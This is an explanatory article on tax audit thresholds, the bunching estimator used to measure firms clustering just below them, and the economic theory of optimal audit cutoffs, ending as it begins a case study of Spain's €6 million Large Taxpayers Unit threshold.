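# Audit cutoffs and bunching just below detection thresholds

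## Audit triggers and how clustering below them is measured

An audit trigger is a value of a reported figure at which the chance or intensity of an audit jumps. Tax offices use triggers because they have far more taxpayers than auditors, and regulators of charities and public purchasing use them for much the same reason. People and firms who know the trigger can often keep their figure on the side with less scrutiny. When enough of them do, reports pile up on that side and thin out on the other. Economists call the pile-up bunching and have had a fairly standard way of measuring it since about 2010.

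Suppose that in the last weeks of the year, a firm expects its annual revenue to reach €5.03 million. The tax office assigns every firm above €5 million to a special unit with more auditors. If crossing the line raises the yearly chance of an audit from 5% to 15%, and an audit costs the firm €50,000 in staff time, advisers' fees and extra tax, the last €30,000 of revenue adds an expected cost of €5,000. At a profit margin of 10%, it earns only €3,000. The firm is better off finishing the year at €4.99 million, even if every figure in its books is correct. It could turn an order away, or it could leave an invoice out of the books, which would also save the tax on that invoice.

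The signal is the figure the rule uses, here revenue. Reports above €5 million are on the flagged side of the trigger, and reports below it are on the unflagged side. The audit-rate gap is the difference in the chance of an audit between the two sides, ten percentage points in this example. Real gaps are similar in size. In *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025) used confidential US audit records and found a gap of 7.5 points at $10 million of company assets in 2002–2003, and 13.7 points in the next two years.

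Whether filers cluster below or above a cutoff depends on the rule. Rules about firm size flag high reports, so firms cluster just below the cutoff. Rules meant to catch hidden income flag people who report too little for their trade, so those people cluster just above it. A firm that understates revenue lowers both its tax bill and its chance of an audit, which makes clustering below a revenue trigger harder to interpret. DeBacker and colleagues point out that understating assets does not directly reduce the tax due, so clustering below an asset trigger is cleaner evidence that firms are avoiding scrutiny.

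In theory, an authority has reasons to prefer a sharp cutoff to a gradual rise in audit rates. A sharp cutoff also makes the response measurable, since a gradual rise would not cause bunching at any particular point.

### The bunching estimator

The method began with Saez (2010), *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, which looked for clusters at kinks in the US income tax, the incomes at which the tax rate on the next dollar changes. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, extended it to notches, where the whole tax bill jumps. In Pakistan, which they studied, moving up a bracket raised the rate on all of a person's income, so someone just over the line could take home more by earning less. This kind of notch produces a cluster of taxpayers just below the line and a gap just above it, while a kink where the rate rises produces only a cluster. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez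 (2015), in *Under the Radar*, applied the method to audits. They define a tax enforcement notch as a point where monitoring, and with it the chance of detection, jumps while the tax rate stays the same.

Researchers compare the distribution of reports that the authority received with the distribution it would have received without the trigger. They can't observe this counterfactual distribution, so they estimate it from reports far enough from the trigger to be unaffected by it.

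1. Sort the reports into narrow bins and count the firms in each. DeBacker and colleagues used bins of $50,000 across the range from $7 million to $13 million.

2. Mark off a window around the trigger and fit a smooth curve to the counts outside it. The usual curve is a polynomial: F = β₀ + β₁y + β₂y² + … + β_q y^q, where F is the count in a bin and y the value at its midpoint. The regression also includes a separate constant for every bin inside the window. These constants soak up whatever happened there, so that only the bins outside shape the curve. Drop the constants, carry the curve across the window, and the result is the estimated counterfactual.

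3. Add up the differences. The excess mass B is the number of firms above the curve on the unflagged side of the window. The missing mass H is the number by which the flagged side falls short of it.

4. Set the edges of the window. On the unflagged side researchers mostly do this by eye, at the bin where the counts stop following their trend and start to climb. On the flagged side they search. They start with an edge close to the trigger, where B comes out large and H small, then widen the window a little at a time and refit the curve until H equals B. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez accept a ratio of H to B between 0.9 and 1.1.

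5. Estimate the error by bootstrapping. The researcher takes the gaps between the fitted curve and the actual counts, draws from them at random with replacement, adds them back to the curve, and repeats the whole estimate on the artificial data. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez do this 200 times. The spread of the results is the standard error.

The last step converts the pile-up, B, from a count of firms into an amount of money by dividing it by h, the height of the counterfactual near the trigger. If every firm in a band of width Δ on the flagged side moved to the trigger, B would be about h × Δ. B / h therefore gives Δ, which the literature calls the average response.

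In a toy example, the trigger is at €5 million, the bins are €100,000 wide, and the fitted curve puts 100 firms in each bin.

| Reported revenue | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4.8–4.9 million | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| €4.9–5.0 million | 100 | 170 | +70 |
| €5.0–5.1 million | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| €5.1–5.2 million | 100 | 60 | −40 |

B is 30 + 70 = 100. With only the first bin above the line in the window, H is 60, which is less than B, so the search continues. Adding the next bin raises H to 60 + 40 = 100, which equals B, so the search stops. The 100 extra firms would normally fill one bin, so the average response is one bin, or €100,000, as if every firm within €100,000 above the line had moved and no other firm had. The missing mass runs out at €5.2 million, so the firm that moved furthest came down about two bins, or €200,000, to reach the line.

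Forty firms stayed in the first bin above the line, where firms had the most reason to move. Kleven and Waseem found similar behavior in Pakistan, where about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed stayed in income ranges where earning less would have left them better off. People who had not filed a return before were more likely to stay. Without the obstacles that kept people from moving, bunching would have been ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. A small cluster is therefore weak evidence that people are indifferent to a rule, since many may not know about it or may find it too difficult to adjust.

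The same reasoning can correct for firms that were held back from moving. In the toy example, 40% of firms in the bin next to the line stayed there. Dividing €100,000 by the 60% share that moved gives about €167,000, an estimate of how far firms would move if nothing held them back. This is a lower bound, because the gain from moving shrinks with distance from the line and the share held back should grow. The upper bound is the point where the missing mass ends, €200,000 above the line. The correction is rougher for audits than for taxes because the tax code sets the cost of crossing a tax notch, while the cost of extra scrutiny differs from firm to firm. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez therefore had to assume a short range in which every firm would gain by moving, and they tried several lengths for it.

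### False alarms

Legislators often set audit triggers at round numbers, and taxpayers often report round numbers too. A taxpayer with poor records may write €5,000,000 simply because it is easy. If the rule flags firms with *more than* €5 million, that report falls on the unflagged side and looks like avoidance. If the rule flags firms with *at least* €5 million, the report falls on the flagged side and hides some of the real avoidance. The usual remedy is to measure the excess of reports at equally round numbers where no rule changes, then subtract that amount at the trigger. More data alone does not solve the problem. Huang (2026) points out in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* that a researcher can measure a spike very precisely and still learn little about behaviour if most of the spike would have existed without the policy.

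Other rules that apply at the same threshold are harder to deal with, because firms may deliberately stay below it to avoid those rules rather than an audit. In the United States, three things changed at $10 million of assets: a different division of the tax authority took over, a longer disclosure form became compulsory, and audit rates jumped. DeBacker and colleagues could separate the effects only because the rules started in different years and one legal class of corporation had to file the form without facing a jump in audits. When several rules start on the same day for the same firms, a histogram cannot show which rule the firms are responding to.

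### What B and H leave open

A firm can stay below the threshold by changing only what it declares, for instance by omitting an invoice, which is called a reporting response. It can also change its underlying activity by refusing an order or postponing an expansion, which is called a real response. Both produce the same histogram, even though omitting invoices reduces tax revenue and refusing orders reduces economic output.

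To tell real changes from misreporting, a researcher needs another source of information. Kleven and Waseem had one for wage earners, whose employers separately reported their pay to the tax authority. Income reported by a third party is hard to falsify, so clustering in those figures is probably real. On that basis, they attributed about two thirds of the wage earners' response to real changes. Who clusters can also be a clue. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed, and he notes that a simple model of tax evasion can account for it. This suggests misreporting, though the self-employed also have more freedom to choose their hours. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez instead checked whether spending on materials and wages moved with reported revenue as it would if firms had really cut output.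 DeBacker and colleagues found it difficult to separate the two responses at all in US corporate returns.

Bunching also doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. The firm in the opening example that turned away an order did nothing illegal, and it had a reason to do so even with perfect books, because an audit takes up an honest firm's time too. Firms can also break the rules without bunching. A firm that hides half of its €6 million revenue reports €3 million, which is far from the threshold.

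As that last firm illustrates, B and H count only moves over short distances. If the special unit's auditors induce firms with €9 million in revenue to report more honestly, that could be the policy's main benefit, but it would shift the upper part of the distribution only slightly to the right and leave B almost unchanged. Setting B equal to H also assumes that every missing firm has moved to the other side of the threshold. If some have closed, or have split into two companies of €2.5 million each, H reaches B too soon and the search for the edge of the window stops early. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that such exits can bias the estimate, and that it can also be biased when one year's figure depends on the last. The standard method overstated bunching among charities. Where the data exist, following the same organisations from year to year avoids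 both problems.

Bunching also undermines regression discontinuity, a popular method for studying the effects of audits by comparing firms just above a trigger with firms just below it. The method is valid only if firms have not chosen their side. Development Impact's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide by World Bank economists, describes the bunching estimator as a close relative that replaces this assumption with two others. The first is that firms move in only one direction and not very far, and the second is that the counterfactual is smooth enough to extrapolate. The guide treats the first as often weaker than it sounds, but the smoothness assumption has caused problems.

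### The identification critique

Everything so far depends on the curve drawn across the window, which cannot be checked against the counts inside it. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) examine this problem when bunching is used to estimate the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share that taxpayers keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. The number of people at a kink depends on how wide a band of incomes the kink draws in, which the elasticity determines, and on how many people would have had incomes in that band without the kink. In the earlier equation B = h × Δ, only B is known. They prove that for any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences reproduces the observed incomes exactly. In their illustration, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all fit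 the same data.

The toy example has the same weakness. Suppose that without the trigger the four bins would have held 110, 130, 90 and 70 firms instead of 100 each, because firms in some large industry happen to have revenues just under €5 million. The total is still 400, and the bins outside the window look no different. With the same observed counts, B is now 20 + 40 = 60, H is 50 + 10 = 60, and the estimated average response halves to half a bin, or €50,000.

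One defence of assuming a straight line is that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this is circular, because the length of the stretch depends on the unknown elasticity. They also measured how much the assumption matters, using married couples' US tax returns from the 1960s at the income where the tax rate rose from zero to about 16%. The table gives elasticities from the straight-line method that Saez used and from the polynomial method, along with the bounds that remain if one assumes only that the unseen density stays between its values at the two edges of the window.

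| Window on each side of the kink | Straight line | Polynomial | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 | 1.516 |

Both point estimates rise steeply as the window widens, and researchers usually choose the window by looking at a graph. With a $4,000 window, the bounds include almost every value that economists have seriously proposed.

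The critique concerns the estimated size of the response. Blomquist and colleagues accept that a positive share of people exactly at a kink shows that people respond, so long as the underlying distribution has no spike of its own. Whether firms respond is often the main question for an audit trigger, and a sharp pile-up next to a matching hole is hard to explain by a coincidence of preferences. Estimates of how many firms moved, and how far, are much less certain than the standard errors suggest. The bootstrap does not capture this uncertainty because it resamples errors from outside the window, while the doubt is about the distribution inside it. Trying other polynomials and windows, the usual robustness check, helps somewhat, but every low-order polynomial is smooth and none would contain the hump in the toy example.

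Song (2024) shows that the response is identifiable if the counterfactual density is analytic, a strong form of smoothness under which any stretch of the curve determines the rest. It also offers a corrected version of the polynomial method, and bounds for cases where that assumption seems too strong. Huang shows that in a simple kink model, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of the order of √((γ + d)/(nd²)) + d^s, up to a cap, where d is the size of the incentive, n the number of reports, γ the share that would sit at the threshold in any case, and s a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the smoothness of the counterfactual. As the incentive grows, sampling error (the square-root term) shrinks, but extrapolation error (d^s) increases because a stronger incentive empties a longer stretch of the curve. Huang's result covers kinks with exact choices, but the trade-off presumably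 holds for audit triggers too, with a wider gap in audit rates making bunching easier to see but leaving more of the counterfactual to be extrapolated.

The more persuasive reply, to my mind's eye of any sceptical reader, is to find a distribution without the trigger and look at it.

Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching and missing mass at the old notches disappeared after Pakistan replaced the notches in its tax schedule for wage earners in 2008. A hump caused by preferences or the mix of industries would have stayed. Comparing a group that faces the trigger with a similar group that does not works the same way.

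Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, formalizes this practice. He assumes only a limit on how fast the density can rise or fall inside the window, which gives a range for the average response instead of a single figure. He checks the limit against a reference distribution from another year or group. Of 27 published bunching papers he reviewed, two thirds already showed such a reference. In nearly all of these, the limit appeared to hold by eye, but formal tests found violations in a substantial minority. The violations were mostly small and mostly occurred where the variable was something other than money. Using a reference distribution also requires assuming that the two years or groups would have looked alike across the window if neither had faced the trigger. This can't be observed, but a researcher can test the assumption on the parts of the two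 distributions outside the window.

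## The theory of audit cutoffs: when a sharp trigger is the best rule

An authority that publishes an audit trigger can expect people to stop just short of it. Economists began working out the best audit rule in the 1980s, and found that under fairly simple assumptions it has a sharp trigger despite this clustering. The clustering is part of the reason the rule is cheap to run. But the result holds only if the authority can keep a promise that it will later want to break, and the result is much less certain when taxpayers dislike risk.

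Earlier models of tax evasion treated the chance of an audit as the same for every return. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, let it depend on the income a taxpayer reports. They compared a lottery, in which the authority picks returns at random, with a cutoff, in which it audits only people who report less than a set income. They found that cutoff rules weakly dominate random ones, meaning they never do worse and sometimes do better. When the tax and the fine are both lump sums, a cutoff is also the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

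The advantage comes from the information in the report. In *Optimal Tax Enforcement*, a review written at the US Treasury, McCubbin (2004) points out that in a lottery every audit has the same expected yield. If one audit is worth its cost, they all are, so the authority audits everyone or no one. A cutoff gives high earners a reason to reveal that they earn at least the cutoff amount, which lets the authority save the cost of auditing them.

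### A worked example

Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the tax is 30% of income. An audit costs the authority 12 and always uncovers the taxpayer's true income. An audited evader pays the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount. Taxpayers are risk neutral, meaning they care only about what they pay on average, and they tell the truth when a lie would gain them nothing.

Hiding one unit of income saves 0.30 in tax, but an evader who is audited pays 0.60 on that unit. If the chance of an audit is 1/2, the expected payment is 0.30, the same as the tax, so hiding income gains nothing. In general, the chance needed to remove the gain is 1/(1 + f), where f is the fine per unit of unpaid tax. A higher chance would cost the authority more without changing anyone's report.

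Now suppose the authority audits half of the reports below a cutoff and none at or above it. People who earn less than the cutoff report truthfully. People who earn more all report the cutoff itself, since it is the lowest report that carries no risk of an audit. The table gives the results per taxpayer for different cutoffs.

| Line | Share of returns with an audit | Tax collected | Cost of audits | Net revenue |
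|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 12.60 | 3.60 | 9.00 |
| 70 | 35% | 13.65 | 4.20 | 9.45 |
| 80 | 40% | 14.40 | 4.80 | 9.60 |
| 90 | 45% | 14.85 | 5.40 | 9.45 |
| 100 | 50% | 15.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |

The best line is 80. Raising the line by one unit brings in another 0.30 from each person who earns above it, but exposes another 1% of taxpayers to audits, at an average cost of 6 each. At 80, a fifth of taxpayers earn above the line, so the gain is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 and the cost is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Raising it further would cost more than it brings in.

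The bottom row is the same as a lottery in which everyone faces a 1/2 chance of an audit, and no lottery does better. With a lower chance, everyone would report zero and the authority would collect only back taxes and fines, which would net less than 9.0. The line at 80 brings in less tax than this lottery because the top fifth earn 90 on average but report 80. They underpay by 3 on average, or 0.6 per taxpayer across the whole population. But the lottery would have audited half of them, and skipping those audits saves 1.2 per taxpayer.

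Under the best rule, a fifth of all reports are at exactly 80. A failing rule can also produce a spike at the audit trigger, so an observer can't tell from the spike alone whether the rule is working. If an official assumed that taxpayers had found a way around the rule and raised the trigger to 90 to catch them, net revenue would fall to 9.45.

The spike at 80 also differs from the clusters that the bunching estimator was built for. The missing mass is above 80, at the true incomes of the people in the spike, rather than on the flagged side below 80, where reports match true incomes.

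### Why the line should be sharp

A gentler rule can collect less revenue for the same audit spending, even if it seems fairer or at least harder to exploit. Suppose that the authority audits half of the reports below 70, a quarter of those from 70 up to 80, and none from 80 up. People earning between 70 and 90 now all report 70 and accept a one-in-four risk of an audit, while people earning more than 90 report 80, so reports cluster at two points instead of one. The audits still cost 4.80 per taxpayer, but the authority collects 14.25 instead of 14.40.

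This two-step rule is an average of two sharp rules, with lines at 70 and 90, and it earns the average of what they earn. If taxpayers are risk neutral, taxes and fines are proportional, and each audit costs the same, any other schedule's net revenue is at most an average of what sharp rules earn, so it can't beat the best sharp rule.

A fixed audit budget complicates this a little. Sanchez and Sobel (1993), in *Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies*, studied a government that sets the tax policy and the budget and leaves the audits to a tax authority that wants as much revenue as possible. They found that the authority's best rule divides reports into at most three groups. As McCubbin describes them, the lowest group faces just enough audits to keep it honest, the highest faces none, and people in between face some audits and under-report anyway. The middle group drops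 out, leaving a single line, if the quantity

t′(y) × [1 − F(y)] / f(y)

falls steadily as income y rises. Here t′(y) is the tax on the next unit of income, F(y) is the share of people who earn less than y, and f(y) is the density of people at y. The top of the fraction reflects how much a slightly higher line collects from everyone above it, and the bottom reflects how many more people the authority has to audit. In the example the quantity is 0.3 × (100 − y), which does fall steadily. It might not if a great many people earned the same wage. Pushing the line through that lump would take a lot of audits for little extra tax, and beyond it the line would become cheap to move again. An authority whose budget ran out partway through the lump could do better with two steps.

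The government in this model also gives the authority a smaller audit budget than the authority wants. The authority counts only revenue, but the government also cares about the burden that audits and fines place on people.

Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) gives the authority much more freedom. It can choose taxes and penalties as well as audits, provided it doesn't take more than a person has. In the best schemes, payments still rise with wealth and the chance of an audit falls with it, so the general shape is the same. But the audits are partly random, and people found to have told the truth get a rebate. The rebate makes honesty more attractive, so the authority needs fewer audits. In Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about this research, Border doubted that rebates would ever become law. He thought it might be unfair to pay some honest people and not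 others at random, and unlikely that lawmakers would agree to reward people for doing what they ought to do anyway.

Even when a single cutoff raises the most money, it lets high earners pay a smaller share of their income. In the example, everyone who earns up to 80 pays 30%, while someone who earns 100 pays 24%. Scotchmer (1987), whose work McCubbin summarizes, showed that the authority can offset this by grouping taxpayers by traits that correlate with true income, such as occupation or source of income, and setting a higher cutoff for the richer groups. Within each group, it still audits the low reports.

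Within this theory, dividing taxpayers into classes also comes closest to justifying size triggers like the €5 million revenue line in the previous section, which flag high reports instead of low ones. Large firms may well warrant more auditors, but this argument works best when taxpayers can't choose their class. If a firm can leave the large-firm class by declaring €4.99 million, the boundary between classes becomes an audit trigger, and the models above don't justify it.

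The models also assume that an audit finds all hidden income. If auditors uncover it only 40% of the time, then even when an audit is certain, the expected payment on a hidden unit is 0.24, which is less than the tax. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (1997) studied this case. McCubbin points out that when an authority raises the cutoff for people whose income is hard to detect, those who earn more than the new cutoff report more, but those who earn between the old and new cutoffs report the minimum, because reporting the old cutoff no longer protects them from an audit.

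### The commitment problem

Once the returns are in, the best rule looks like a waste of money. Everyone who reported less than 80 told the truth, so the 4.8 per taxpayer the authority is about to spend on audits will recover nothing. The only people who lied reported 80. They hide 10 on average, so auditing one of them would bring in 6 and cost 12. An authority that looks only at this year's revenue will cancel all of the audits. Taxpayers who expect this will report nothing next year, and then audits will be worth their cost again.

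The rule therefore depends on commitment, the authority's ability to carry out the announced audits even when it has nothing left to gain from them. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) thought this unrealistic and called such announcements "empty threats" in *The Tax Compliance Game*. In their model, taxpayers file first, and the authority then carries out only the audits that pay.

In the worked example, an authority without commitment will audit some reports of a given size and skip others only if an audit recovers, on average, exactly what it costs. The people who file those reports must then be hiding 20 on average, because 20 × 0.60 = 12. In one equilibrium, everyone who earns more than 40 reports 20 less than they earn, and everyone who earns less than 40 reports zero. The authority's audit rates make these the best reports to file.

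| Reported income | True income | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 40 | 49% |
| 20 | 40 | 48% |
| 40 | 60 | 43% |
| 60 | 80 | 32% |
| 70 | 90 | 20% |
| 80 | 100 | 0% |

For a report x between 20 and 80, the chance of an audit is ½ × (1 − e^((x − 80)/20)). A report between 0 and 20 would face the same 49% chance as a report of zero, so nobody files a report in that range.

Without commitment, there is no sharp cutoff. The chance of an audit falls gradually to zero as reported income rises, and only the richest taxpayer reports 80. Reports cluster at zero because it is the lowest possible report, not because audits stop there. Almost everyone lies, and net revenue is 9.0, so the ability to commit is worth 0.6 per taxpayer in this example. This also suggests that bunching at an announced audit cutoff is a sign that taxpayers believe the announcement.

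In the example, everyone above 40 hides the same amount because every audit costs the same and always succeeds. In *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) let the authority choose how much effort to put into checking each return, and more effort gives it a better chance of finding the truth. The authority again puts less effort into checking higher reports, but higher earners now hide less than lower earners. McCubbin explains that if higher earners hid more, the authority would want to shift its effort towards the high reports.

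Graetz and colleagues simplified the problem to two incomes, high and low, and added people who always tell the truth. Suppose that half of taxpayers have the high income, that falsely reporting the low one saves 30 in tax, and that an audit costs 12. Catching a cheat recovers the 30 in tax plus a fine of 30, so auditing low reports breaks even when a fifth of them are false (0.2 × 60 = 12). This share does not depend on how many people are willing to cheat, provided there are enough of them. If their number doubles, each one cheats half as often. If fewer than a quarter of high earners are willing to cheat, audits cost more than they recover, so none take place and everyone willing to cheat does so undetected.

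That model lets the authority audit as often as it likes. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) instead limits the number of audits. Each person who cheats uses up some of that limited supply and makes cheating safer for the others, so when the budget binds, every high earner generally cheats. By the paper's estimate, even if the fine were three times the evaded tax, the authority would need to be able to audit more than a quarter of all returns to get any compliance at all. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was auditing about 2%. Compliance in the United States was nevertheless far above zero, so something outside the model must explain most of it. The obvious candidates seem to be habitually honest taxpayers and employers who report wages to the authority, neither of which the model includes.

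Commitment is harder still when auditors have their own goals. If the authority pays them for the evasion they uncover, they will ignore the low reports, where everyone is honest, and audit the reports at the cutoff, where everyone is lying. If it pays them nothing extra, they have no reason to do the work. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012) started from this problem in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, which studies the Italian agency that audits firms' labor taxes. The agency's audit records were consistent with auditors who try to catch as many cheats as possible. The researchers then fitted a model to the records and simulated a switch to a committed cutoff. Simulated revenue rose by only about 5%, partly because the agency was already collecting more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. This figure depends on the model being right about firms that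 no auditor visited, but it suggests that the theoretical advantage of a cutoff may be modest in practice.

An authority has some ways to commit itself to an audit plan. McCubbin describes a scheme by Melumad and Mookherjee in which the government fixes the audit budget and pays the authority most when it spends the whole budget and collects no fines. The scheme still relies on a promise, since the government could change the pay scheme once the returns are in, but a budget law is harder to undo quietly than an audit plan. Automatic matching is more practical. When a computer compares every return with the wages that employers have reported, a mismatch triggers a check whether or not anyone still thinks it worthwhile. McCubbin also criticizes the IRS's aim of reducing the number of audits that lead to no change in tax. If audits deter people, an audit that finds nothing may be a sign that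 the policy works.

### When audits should be random

The worked example has a sharp cutoff, but the authority audits only a random half of the returns below it. Under Reinganum and Wilde's original rule, the authority audited every report below the cutoff. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, showed exactly when a rule of that kind can be efficient.

They returned to Border and Sobel's setting, in which the authority chooses the payments and the audits, and allowed the cost of auditing to rise with the audit probability in any way. A scheme is efficient if no other scheme collects more from some people without collecting less from anyone else or auditing anyone more often. All-or-nothing audits are efficient only when each person owes a fixed sum, or everything they have if that is less. Every other efficient scheme needs some random audits. Under the fixed-sum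 scheme, the authority audits everyone who pays less than the fixed sum and no one else. A simple debt works the same way, because the lender has no reason to look into the finances of a borrower who repays in full but will want to check one who says the money isn't there. The lump-sum tax in Reinganum and Wilde's first model is also a scheme of this kind.

The note also adds a stricter test than efficiency, called tightness. A scheme is tight if no alternative improves on it by earning the authority at least as much from every type of person while making a lie at least as costly for every type. All tight schemes are efficient, and an authority loses nothing by considering only these. Tightness also determines the order in which to use refunds. At low reports, the authority should give money back only after an audit has confirmed the report. At higher ones, it should raise that refund to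 its maximum before it refunds anything to people it has not audited, because a richer person who has filed a false report can collect a refund that comes without an audit, while only honest people can collect one that follows an audit.

All of this assumes that taxpayers are risk-neutral. Most people would pay something to avoid a gamble, which weakens the case for a cutoff. McCubbin notes that if taxpayers dislike risk, random audits can raise more than a cutoff in Reinganum and Wilde's model. Mookherjee and Png (1989) also replaced revenue with social welfare as the goal. In their solution, everyone faces some chance of an audit, except possibly people who report the highest payment, and nobody faces a certain one. A cutoff partway up the scale, above which nobody is audited, is therefore not optimal in their model.

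### Hidden and sloped triggers

Authorities often keep their triggers secret. The IRS scores returns with a secret formula, so taxpayers can't aim for a cutoff without knowing where it is. Secrecy removes the spike, but in the worked example it also loses money.

Suppose taxpayers know only that the line is somewhere between 60 and 100, with every position equally likely. The chance of an audit, as they see it, falls gradually from 1/2 at a report of 60 to zero at 100. Someone who earns more than 60 does best to report the midpoint between 60 and their true income, so someone who earns 100 reports 80. Reports that would have been spread from 60 to 100 now fall between 60 and 80, and that range holds twice as many reports as normal but has no spike. Net revenue is 9.2, compared with 9.6 when the line is public and set at 80.

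Announcing the line matters even more when audits are scarce. If the authority can audit only a fifth of all returns and spreads the audits over everyone, the risk is too low to deter anybody, so everyone reports zero and net revenue is 3.6. If it instead announces a line at 40 and uses the same number of audits below it, people with incomes below 40 face a 1/2 chance of audit and report truthfully. Everyone else pays tax on 40, and net revenue is 7.2. Lazear (2006) made this argument about traffic police in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. When police are few, it is better to tell drivers where they are, so that drivers at least slow down there. But secrecy can make drivers keep to the limit everywhere if police are plentiful or fines are heavy.

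The authority has a reason to prefer secrecy when taxpayers dislike risk, since some of them will report more to be safe. In a later model by Reinganum and Wilde, which McCubbin describes, taxpayers are unsure how costly audits are for the authority. A little of this uncertainty raises revenue, but a lot lowers it. McCubbin doubts that the case for uncertainty survives once the worry it causes taxpayers counts as a harm.

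An experiment in Minnesota suggests that some people report extra income to avoid an audit. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) found that some high-income taxpayers reported less income after learning that the state would certainly review their returns. They may have been reporting extra to avoid selection and stopped when it could no longer help, or they may have expected a negotiation and reported a low figure as an opening offer. McCubbin mentions both explanations, and the result doesn't show which is right. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) tested disclosure itself on small Italian firms.

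An authority can also make a sharp cutoff look gradual to taxpayers without hiding its rule. *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) models an authority that holds information the taxpayer can't see, such as reports from banks and employers. For any one file, the chance of an audit might drop steeply once the reported income matches what the authority expects. But the taxpayer doesn't know what the authority expects and has to average over the possibilities, so the chance of an audit can seem to fall gradually as reported income rises. This smoothness is partly an assumption that Caspi and colleagues made to keep the mathematics manageable. They acknowledge that the best audit rate could jump to 100% when a return contradicts a bank's or employer's report.

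Hungerman (2021), in *Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches*, found that more bunching can accompany a more efficient tax, so an authority may not want to eliminate it. In a simulation, enforcement notches with more bunching could produce higher welfare than notches with less. A system with bunching could also do better than a flat-rate tax that raised the same revenue with no evasion.

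The worked example suggests how this could happen. People in the cluster pay tax on 80 however much more they earn, so they keep all of any extra income and the tax gives them no reason to work less. People below the line lose 30% of each extra unit. The tax therefore discourages less work when more of the population is in the cluster. This explanation applies to rules that flag low reports, but a size trigger has the opposite effect because extra revenue can push a firm into the flagged group.

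Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, studied a related problem in which an agent can secretly falsify what a test measures, at a cost. The tester wants to approve only cases that meet some standard. If the pass mark is set at that standard, agents just short of it have an incentive to falsify their way over. The best test sets a stricter pass mark than the true standard and randomly approves some of the cases that fall short. The chance of approval without cheating makes costly falsification less tempting. Some agents who meet the true standard still have to falsify to reach the stricter mark, so even the best test involves some manipulation.

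### Four conditions for clustering at a line

People cluster right at a cutoff, rather than elsewhere on the safe side of it, only under certain conditions. Changing the worked example's assumptions one at a time shows which conditions matter.

**The gain rises with the signal.** A person must want to move the figure toward the flagged side and keep gaining all the way to the line. Taxpayers in the example want to report as little as possible, so they stop at the last safe value. If the tax were the same at every report above 80, someone who earned 95 would have no reason to prefer 80 to 95, and reports would spread out over the whole safe range. (In the example the figure that brings the gain is the amount hidden. Under a size trigger it is the reported figure itself.)

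**The penalty jumps.** For reports to bunch at the line, the expected cost must rise abruptly there. In the equilibrium without commitment, the chance of an audit changes gradually with the report, and each taxpayer chooses a different report. They evade at least as much as before, but a histogram of their reports has no spike at 80. The jump must also be large enough. If the chance of an audit below the line were 1/3 instead of 1/2, the expected payment on a hidden unit would be only 0.20, and everyone would ignore the line and report zero.

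**The agent knows where the line is.** If the line is hidden somewhere between 60 and 100, the excess reports spread across a band 20 units wide. Agents can learn the line without an official announcement. An accountant with many clients could work it out by seeing which of them the authority audits, and people who file every year have time to learn from experience. A cluster that forms slowly after a rule changes is consistent with this kind of learning.

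**The agent can control the signal precisely.** Taxpayers in the example can report any number they like. A firm has less control over a figure like its year-end assets, which depends on when customers pay and what its property is worth that day. Suppose the final figure can miss the intended one by up to 5 in either direction. Someone who earned 100 would aim for 85 to be sure of not falling below 80, and such people's reports would scatter evenly between 80 and 90. They would be avoiding the audit just as deliberately as before, but their reports would form a low, wide hump set back from the line, which the bunching estimator might well treat as part of the distribution's normal shape.

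## Spain: firms reporting just under €6 million in revenue

Since 1995, Spain's tax authority has paid closer attention to firms with more than about €6 million in yearly revenue. The threshold is public and didn't change for more than a decade, so firms and their accountants had plenty of time to learn it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found a clear cluster of firms just below it. They also had data on the wages, materials and profits those firms reported, which gives some idea of how the firms ended up below the threshold.

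### The Large Taxpayers Unit

The tax authority set the threshold at one billion pesetas (€6.01 million) in revenue. Firms above it come under the Large Taxpayers Unit. They make up only 2% of firms that file a corporate tax return but report about 80% of taxable profit.

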